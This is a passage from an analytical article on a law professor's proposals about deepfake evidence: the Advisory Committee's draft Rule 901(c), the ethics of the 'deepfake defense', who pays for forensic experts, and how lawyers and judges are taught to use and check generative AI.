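Delfino replied that jurors don't ask why the judge rules on hearsay or expert testimony, and that a clear instruction can prevent confusion. Her sample instruction tells jurors not to speculate about evidence the judge has excluded, but Capra was worried about the videos they do see. The better answer is his compromise, which lets jurors assess an admitted video for themselves. Her revision may work the same way in practice.

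Riana Pfefferkorn, who has written about deepfakes in court, doubts that courts need a new rule. As Capra summarises her view, courts have dealt with doctored photographs for generations, and the mere possibility of fakery doesn't justify a high bar today any more than it did 150 years ago. She expects deepfakes to make authentication more expensive, perhaps because more cases will need experts, but thinks existing rules are adequate.

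A Colorado appeals court took a similar approach in 2019. It refused to impose strict authentication rules on every recording but said judges should usually look more closely when a party makes a plausible claim of falsification. Capra adds that the committee considered and rejected special rules for emails and social media in 2014, and that courts then managed without great difficulty.

Delfino cites Pfefferkorn's work but doesn't answer this argument directly. Her closest reply is that deepfakes can invent events, cheaply and in large numbers, whereas older forgeries distorted real ones. Grimm makes a similar point in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, saying there was "never fake evidence that so many people could produce so convincingly". They are right that the technology is different, but whether courts need a different rule depends more on how often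 deepfakes come before judges and whether judges handle them badly.

### What the Advisory Committee did

Grimm and Grossman presented their first proposal to the committee in October 2023. It would have amended part of Rule 901(b) to require extra information about the software once there was reason to suspect AI. That requirement would have been awkward for someone like Maria, who would say that no such software was involved. The committee heard from more speakers in April 2024 and continued to work on a draft. By May 2026, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026), the committee had spent six meetings on deepfakes and had drafted a Rule 901(c) but had not approved it.

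In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), a witness noted that the reporter, in a November 2025 memorandum, had found no reported case discussing a deepfake offered as evidence. Delfino had cited four cases from 2021 to show that courts already faced the problem. As she describes them, those cases involved claims that an image or post was fake, not a finding that someone had put a deepfake into evidence.

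The committee also asked the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, to survey federal judges. Only 15 of the 931 judges who responded had dealt with a deepfake issue. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that most would give no weight to an objection consisting only of the word "deepfake". Many judges thus already apply something like the first step of Delfino's revision.

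The survey can't count deepfakes that nobody noticed. Her revision wouldn't catch those either, because it requires someone to challenge the recording with evidence. Her 2023 draft would have brought more recordings before a judge, but would have taken much more court time.

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to propose an amendment for now. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs it, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the committee will keep a draft in reserve so that it can act quickly if deepfakes become a serious problem. Rulemaking takes at least three years. A finished draft would save some of that time, but public comment and approval would still take much more.

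The reserve draft is close to the reporter's amendment. The challenger must present enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI fabricated the item, and the proponent must then show that the item is more likely than not authentic. According to the accompanying note, a witness vouching for the item will not ordinarily be enough at that stage. Ben's testimony in Maria's case would probably fall short, so the draft does much of what Delfino wanted her reliability requirement to do, without a separate test. The draft also requires the challenger to give notice before trial. Delfino says her rule would make judges resolve these disputes early, but her text sets no deadline.

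The draft and Delfino both use the term "generative artificial intelligence", but the committee took its definition from a 2023 executive order, so the shared wording isn't evidence that she influenced the draft. The committee had not settled on the term, and Furman reports that it wanted advice from technical experts on whether a rule should cover all AI and whether courts need the rule.

At the same meeting, the committee unanimously recommended publishing changes to Rule 104 for public comment. The changes would add the more-likely-than-not standard, which Capra had found missing from Delfino's first draft, to Rule 104(a), but would not move the decision on authentication from the jury to the judge.

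Reactions to the delay were mixed. Legaltech Monitor's *As Deepfake Evidence Spreads Rulemaking Efforts Stay Stuck in Development* (2026) reported that many judges wanted guidance, though few had faced the problem. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI evidence project, amid concerns about burdens on lawyers and how to define AI.

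The committee scheduled its next meeting for October 15, 2026, in Boston. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporations and defense lawyers, describes plans for an October symposium. The symposium would consider whether Rule 901(c) and a companion rule on AI-generated evidence are necessary, and how to make them workable. On October 16, IBTimes UK still described changes to the evidence rules as under consideration.

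## Lawyers' ethics, the cost of experts and the use of generative AI

With the evidence rules unchanged for now, a lawyer can still suggest to a jury that genuine recorded evidence might be a deepfake. Delfino calls this the deepfake defense when the lawyer has no good grounds for the claim and hopes jurors have heard enough about AI to distrust the evidence. She used the term in *Deepfakes on Trial* and then wrote a separate article about it, *The Deepfake Defense*, which the Ohio State Law Journal published in 2024.

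The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had already coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain once the public knows that convincing fakes exist. Delfino asked whether a lawyer may use that advantage for a client, and what a court can do about it.

### Honest and dishonest challenges

In *Deepfake defense emergence needs ethical oversight* (2023), a newspaper column, Delfino worried about lawyers who sow doubt even when they "know the evidence is genuine". In *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities* (2025), an article for Law360, she described the deepfake defense as "an assertion that seemingly genuine evidence has been digitally falsified". The later wording is too broad because it would cover a lawyer with excellent reasons for suspicion, including one who turns out to be right.

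Her guide for litigators, *Litigation Strategies for Dealing with "Deepfake" Evidence in Federal Court* (2025), describes how to challenge a recording honestly. A lawyer who suspects a recording is fake should ask the other side for the complete file, then find out who made it, how they made it and who has had it since. The lawyer can also request the metadata, question witnesses under oath before trial and, if the case is worth enough, hire a forensic expert. The next step is to ask the judge to exclude the recording. A lawyer who loses that argument should keep all the forensic evidence, because a federal court can sometimes reopen a civil judgment within a year if new technology shows that the recording was fake.

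Some of the guide's advice on cross-examination comes close to the tactic Delfino condemns. She tells lawyers to build the jury's skepticism and suggests asking whether a witness owns any apps for altering recordings, which nearly everyone with a smartphone does. The question is fair if the lawyer has already found something wrong with the file, but otherwise it is mostly a way to make an ordinary witness look suspicious.

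### The trial of Guy Reffitt

Delfino's main example is Guy Reffitt, whom a federal jury convicted on five counts over the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. She writes in her column that his lawyer told the jury the evidence against him was a deepfake.

*The Other Side Says Your Evidence Is A Deepfake. Now What?* (Ferraro and Gurney, 2022) describes a milder exchange in the trial transcript. The prosecution's evidence included video from Reffitt's own helmet camera, in which he shouted that he was "packing heat". His lawyer asked the FBI agent who had analysed his devices whether she had heard of deepfakes. She had, but said she was "woefully underprepared" to answer questions about them.

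The prosecution objected, and the judge asked the lawyer for his good-faith basis. He said he planned to ask whether anyone had altered the exhibits, and the judge let him continue. The agent said she had no reason to think the images were deepfakes, but admitted that she hadn't checked. The lawyer asked her nothing more. Mitchell, a law student writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, is more critical of the exchange, saying that the lawyer could not support a theory of AI manipulation and that the judge should not have entertained it.

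Reffitt's lawyer may have gone further elsewhere in the trial, but in this exchange he asked whether the FBI had checked its evidence, and the agent had not checked it. That seems a reasonable question for a defense lawyer, even about a genuine video. The jury convicted Reffitt anyway, and the judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2025.

### The rules Delfino finds wanting

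In her column, Delfino reviews the existing ways to punish a deepfake defense and finds a gap in each. The Model Rules in the table are the American Bar Association's template for the ethics rules that states adopt for lawyers.

| Existing control | What it does | The gap, according to Delfino |
|---|---|---|
| A court's inherent power | Lets a judge punish misconduct by lawyers | Judges are reluctant to use it against oral argument |
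| Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure | Penalises baseless claims in signed papers | It doesn't cover what a lawyer says to a jury |
| Lawsuits for defamation or fraud | Let an injured person claim damages | Lawyers are immune for statements made in litigation |
| Model Rule 3.3 | Forbids false statements to a court and evidence the lawyer knows is false | It doesn't expressly limit attacks on genuine evidence |

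Delfino is mostly right about Rule 11 but could have gone further. The rule covers only civil cases, so it wouldn't have applied to Reffitt's lawyer even if he had put his doubts in writing. Similar rules can work well against false filings. Crowell & Moring's *Navigating deepfakes in litigation arbitration and mediation* describes a California case from September 2025 in which a plaintiff without a lawyer filed AI-generated videos of supposed witnesses. The trial court permanently dismissed the lawsuit under the state's rule on certified filings. But such rules don't reach a lawyer who only hints to a jury that a video is fake, because the lawyer hasn't filed anything.

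Delfino also overstated the case when she wrote that nothing in the ethics rules prevents a lawyer from relying on the deepfake defense. Model Rule 3.1 forbids frivolous positions, meaning those without a basis in law and fact. Mitchell treats it as a limit on baseless deepfake claims, as does Langham (2026), who writes for the Maryland State Bar Association. Model Rule 3.4 bars lawyers at trial from alluding to matters that admissible evidence won't support, which fits a baseless closing argument fairly well. Delfino's column mentions neither rule. Her complaint that regulators underenforce the ethics rules is more convincing, though adding another rule wouldn't fix underenforcement.

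She proposed extending the procedural rules to lawyers' oral statements and adding an ethics rule on arguments that exploit the existence of deepfakes. She also wanted to clarify the law on "unreasonable and vexatious" conduct so that it clearly covers the deepfake defense. Under that law, federal courts can make lawyers personally pay the extra costs they cause.

### Would her reforms deter honest defense lawyers?

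That depends on the wording of the new ethics rule, which the column doesn't give. If the rule punished only lawyers who know a recording is genuine, honest lawyers would have little to fear. But it would rarely lead to punishment, because a lawyer's claim to have had doubts is hard to disprove. It probably wouldn't have led to punishment for Reffitt's lawyer, who told the judge only that he wanted to ask about alterations.

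A rule requiring evidence of tampering before a lawyer could mention deepfakes would have stopped the questions in Reffitt's trial. It would also silence a lawyer whose client insists he isn't the man in the video but can't afford an analyst. Model Rule 3.1 gives defense lawyers unusual freedom to make the prosecution prove every element of its case, even if they have no competing story. Ferraro and Gurney add that the professional standards for defense lawyers call for evaluating the prosecution's evidence, including possible retesting.

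A narrower rule would let lawyers ask how the police checked a recording but forbid them to tell jurors it is fake unless they have evidence. Honest lawyers could accept this rule, and it is so close to Model Rule 3.4 that a comment explaining how the existing rule applies to deepfakes might be enough.

Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), in *Deepest Fakes*, doubt that the deepfake defense is a problem. They argue that lawyers can attack any evidence as unreliable, and that an unsupported attack shouldn't carry much weight. They cite appeals courts in Illinois and Virginia that refused to treat recordings as suspect merely because deepfakes exist. If jurors become warier of video, Diamantis and colleagues see that as "the system working as intended".

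The two rulings only partly address Delfino's concern, which is what a lawyer says after the jury has seen a recording. They are about whether the jury may see it at all. The Virginia court said that remaining doubts could go to the weight of the evidence, which is what a lawyer using a deepfake defense would dispute. However, Reffitt's jurors heard the questions about deepfakes and still convicted him.

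Judges don't always tolerate such claims either. In *Huang v. Tesla*, a wrongful death case, Tesla refused to admit that a video of Elon Musk discussing the safety of its Autopilot software was genuine, arguing that Musk was a likely target for deepfakes. According to Mitchell, the court rebuked the company and warned that any famous person could use the same excuse to disown recorded statements. Delfino told NPR in 2023 that the situation was "sort of like the wild, wild west". Mitchell's survey partly supports her, since it found that judges' responses were sharply inconsistent, though it found very few cases.

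### Who pays the expert?

It can be expensive to challenge a recording honestly, or to defend a genuine recording against a dishonest challenge. Delfino discussed this problem in *Pay-to-Play* (2025), an article in the Seton Hall Law Review, and summarised her proposals in the Law360 article. She says hiring a forensic expert can cost "tens of thousands of dollars". Chuck Kellner of the legal software company Everlaw gives much lower figures in the article that NAPCO republished, from a few hundred dollars for hourly consulting to several thousand for a project, with higher fees in high-profile cases. The difference may depend on how much work the expert does and whether the case goes to trial. Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) reported that there weren't enough forensic analysts to verify suspected fakes.

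In US civil cases, each side normally pays for its own experts, win or lose. Some laws let the winner recover costs, but in 1987 the Supreme Court limited what winners in federal court can recover for experts to an attendance fee and travel expenses, unless Congress clearly allows more. The attendance fee is $40 a day. A judge can appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, but Delfino says the parties typically split the bill and that hardship rarely excuses anyone from paying. She adds that legal aid groups often lack the money or technical knowledge to help, and that no government program subsidises forensic experts in civil cases.

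She also says that contingency fee agreements, under which a lawyer takes a share of any winnings, mostly don't cover forensic testing. That may be too pessimistic, because lawyers working on contingency often advance the cost of experts, though they have little reason to in a case that won't pay much.

Poor criminal defendants can sometimes get public money for experts. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the Supreme Court said a state must give a poor defendant a fair opportunity to present a defense. An article from Temple Law School describes a later federal appeals decision that found no clear right to a funded expert outside mental health. Funding can also run out. Bloomberg Law's *Court Experts Strained by US Funding Lapse Caused by Shutdown* (2025) reported that experts working for court-funded defense lawyers, including computer forensic analysts, had gone four months without pay, and that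 some were refusing assignments.

### "Deepfake proponent pays"

Delfino proposes that a party that introduces a deepfake, or claims that the other side's evidence is one, should at first pay for the forensic work and any related hearings. If that party shows financial hardship and a good-faith basis for the claim, the judge could shift the cost to the opponent or appoint a neutral expert at the court's expense. She compares this to a California family law statute that lets judges order one spouse to contribute to the other's legal costs. She also wants Congress to let winning parties recover the cost of digital forensic experts.

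She calls the principle "deepfake proponent pays", which is confusing because in most disputes the challenger pays first. Nobody who offers a fake as genuine will admit it and volunteer to pay, so unless the recording is openly artificial, the only party the judge can identify at the start is the one who says it's fake. Delfino says this places responsibility on the party with the best information and control over the evidence, but that is usually the party that offered the recording.

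The rule would still have helped in one of her examples. In 2021 Pennsylvania prosecutors accused a mother of making deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading rivals. According to Delfino, the woman couldn't afford a forensic examination, and a firm offered its services free only after the case drew press attention. The prosecutors later dropped the deepfake allegation, and Ferraro and Gurney write that the videos appear to have been real. Because the prosecutors had alleged the deepfakes, Delfino's rule would have made them pay for the analysis.

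The Law360 proposal fits less well with her view of criminal cases in general. In the NAPCO article, she imagines a defendant who says that footage of him robbing a bank is a deepfake. She says the government should pay for the expert because it has the burden of proof. Under the Law360 proposal, the defendant would pay first because he alleges the deepfake, and he would have to prove hardship to avoid paying. This exception would protect a destitute defendant with a plausible claim, but a defendant with modest savings might have to spend them. An explicit exemption for criminal defendants would remove the conflict, but the Law360 article doesn't include one.

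### The Christopher Pelkey video

Delfino opens the Law360 article with a video that doesn't fit her argument very well. In May 2025 an Arizona court sentenced Gabriel Horcasitas for killing Christopher Pelkey in a road rage incident. Pelkey's family played a video of almost four minutes in which an AI-generated Pelkey spoke to his killer and expressed forgiveness. The defense didn't object at the time but later claimed that the video had contributed to a harsher sentence. The judge imposed the maximum, according to Jurva's *AI, Ethics, and the Law*, an account of a webinar Delfino gave for Everlaw.

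The video carried a disclaimer that AI had made it. Delfino calls it a deepfake in a footnote, though she acknowledges that the family wasn't trying to deceive the court. Nobody offered it as a real recording, so there was no dispute over authenticity for an expert to settle, and the video is weak evidence that people can't afford to challenge deepfakes.

Delfino makes a better point about the content, which is that an AI likeness can be made to say things the dead person never would have said, and the judge has no way to check. Forensic analysis wouldn't help, however much money the defense had. A more useful safeguard would be to give the defense the video and its script before the hearing, and Delfino recommends early disclosure of all AI-generated evidence.

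### Can a poor litigant afford to use her evidence rule?

Delfino's concern about cost is in tension with her revised evidence rule. In *Deepfakes on Trial 2.0*, she expects a challenger to start with expert or forensic proof, though her draft doesn't require it. She says the rule spreads the burdens more fairly.

Suppose Maria sues a bar, saying its doorman punched her. The bar offers its own security video, which shows her hitting him first, and she says it's a deepfake. If judges demand expert or forensic proof of that, Maria needs an analyst before the bar has to prove anything more. If she can't pay for one, the ordinary low standard applies and the jury will probably see the video. The rule would help a rich challenger much more, since they could buy a report and force a poor opponent to find more proof that a genuine recording is reliable.

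Delfino's cost proposal could solve much of this if the judge applied it first. Maria would show hardship and explain her suspicion, perhaps with a friend's testimony that she never touched the doorman. The judge could then make the bar pay for an analyst or appoint a neutral one, and Maria could use the results to meet the threshold in the evidence rule. This would work only if a "good faith basis" required less evidence than that threshold. Otherwise, Maria would need an expert's findings to get the money for an expert. Delfino doesn't explain in her Law360 article how the two proposals fit together.

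Courts could also read the draft rule literally and let parties meet the threshold with ordinary witnesses. This would be cheaper, but it would give up some of the protection against baseless claims that Delfino wanted the threshold to provide.

### Generative AI in class and in court

Delfino's teaching is closer to her work on lawyers' ethics than to her work on evidence. LMU Loyola Law School lists her courses as including civil procedure, professional responsibility, appellate advocacy and generative AI in legal practice. It does not list evidence, although her CV gives it as a teaching interest. Her standing in evidence law therefore rests on her research and the training she gives judges.

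Delfino has served on the school's AI task force and created the generative AI course with her colleague Yan Slavinskiy. Costello's *Generative AI in Legal Practice Confronts Real-World Peril and Promise* describes how students in the course compare memos written by hand with memos written by AI and test how a language model analyses a hypothetical case. They also learn to use AI to write search terms for an ordinary legal database, which is fairly safe because the database supplies real cases. Delfino and Slavinskiy advise students to practise on subjects they already know well, so that they can spot mistakes. Delfino warns that AI won't necessarily make a lawyer's life easier, partly because of all the checking it requires.

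The checking matters because language models sometimes invent cases, and lawyers have filed them in court. Slavinskiy put the number of documented decisions sanctioning lawyers for misusing generative AI at 300 and rising. In the Everlaw webinar, Delfino said that a language model is "a prediction engine, not a legal database", and that lawyers and judges sometimes trust its confident answers more than their junior colleagues or their own instincts. In LMU's *Legal AI tools hallucinate less*, she makes a similar point about established research services, suggesting that people rely on tools such as Lexis because of trust built up in the past, "to their detriment".

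Delfino advises lawyers to check everything before it goes to a court or a client. She also recommends asking expert witnesses about their sources, after an expert on AI misinformation gave a court a declaration with fake citations. California's State Bar has proposed ethics changes along similar lines. According to Pfefferkorn's *Comment to the California State Bar on AI-related proposed ethics rule changes* (2026), the changes would require lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of AI and to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

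Delfino spoke on AI, ethics and evidence at a seminar run by Louisiana's judicial college and a lawyers' association in March 2025. In April she gave a keynote on generative AI and lawyers' duty of candor, or honesty towards the court, at a Gonzaga Law School ethics conference, and in June she taught Illinois judges about AI evidence. She has also trained judges in Canada.

Judges have made the same mistakes as lawyers. The ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors such as made-up quotes. A Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on fake cases. A judge's errors can do more damage than a lawyer's because a ruling binds the parties and other courts may follow it.

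Delfino has been working on an article, "Artificial Authority", about whether judges should disclose their use of AI. It appears to be unpublished and isn't on the school's list of her publications. Her own career raises a difficulty for any disclosure rule, since the opinions she drafted at the Court of Appeal never carried her name. A rule that made judges disclose help from AI but not from staff attorneys would have to justify the difference. One possible reason is that a judge can hold a staff attorney, but not an AI system, accountable for a made-up case.
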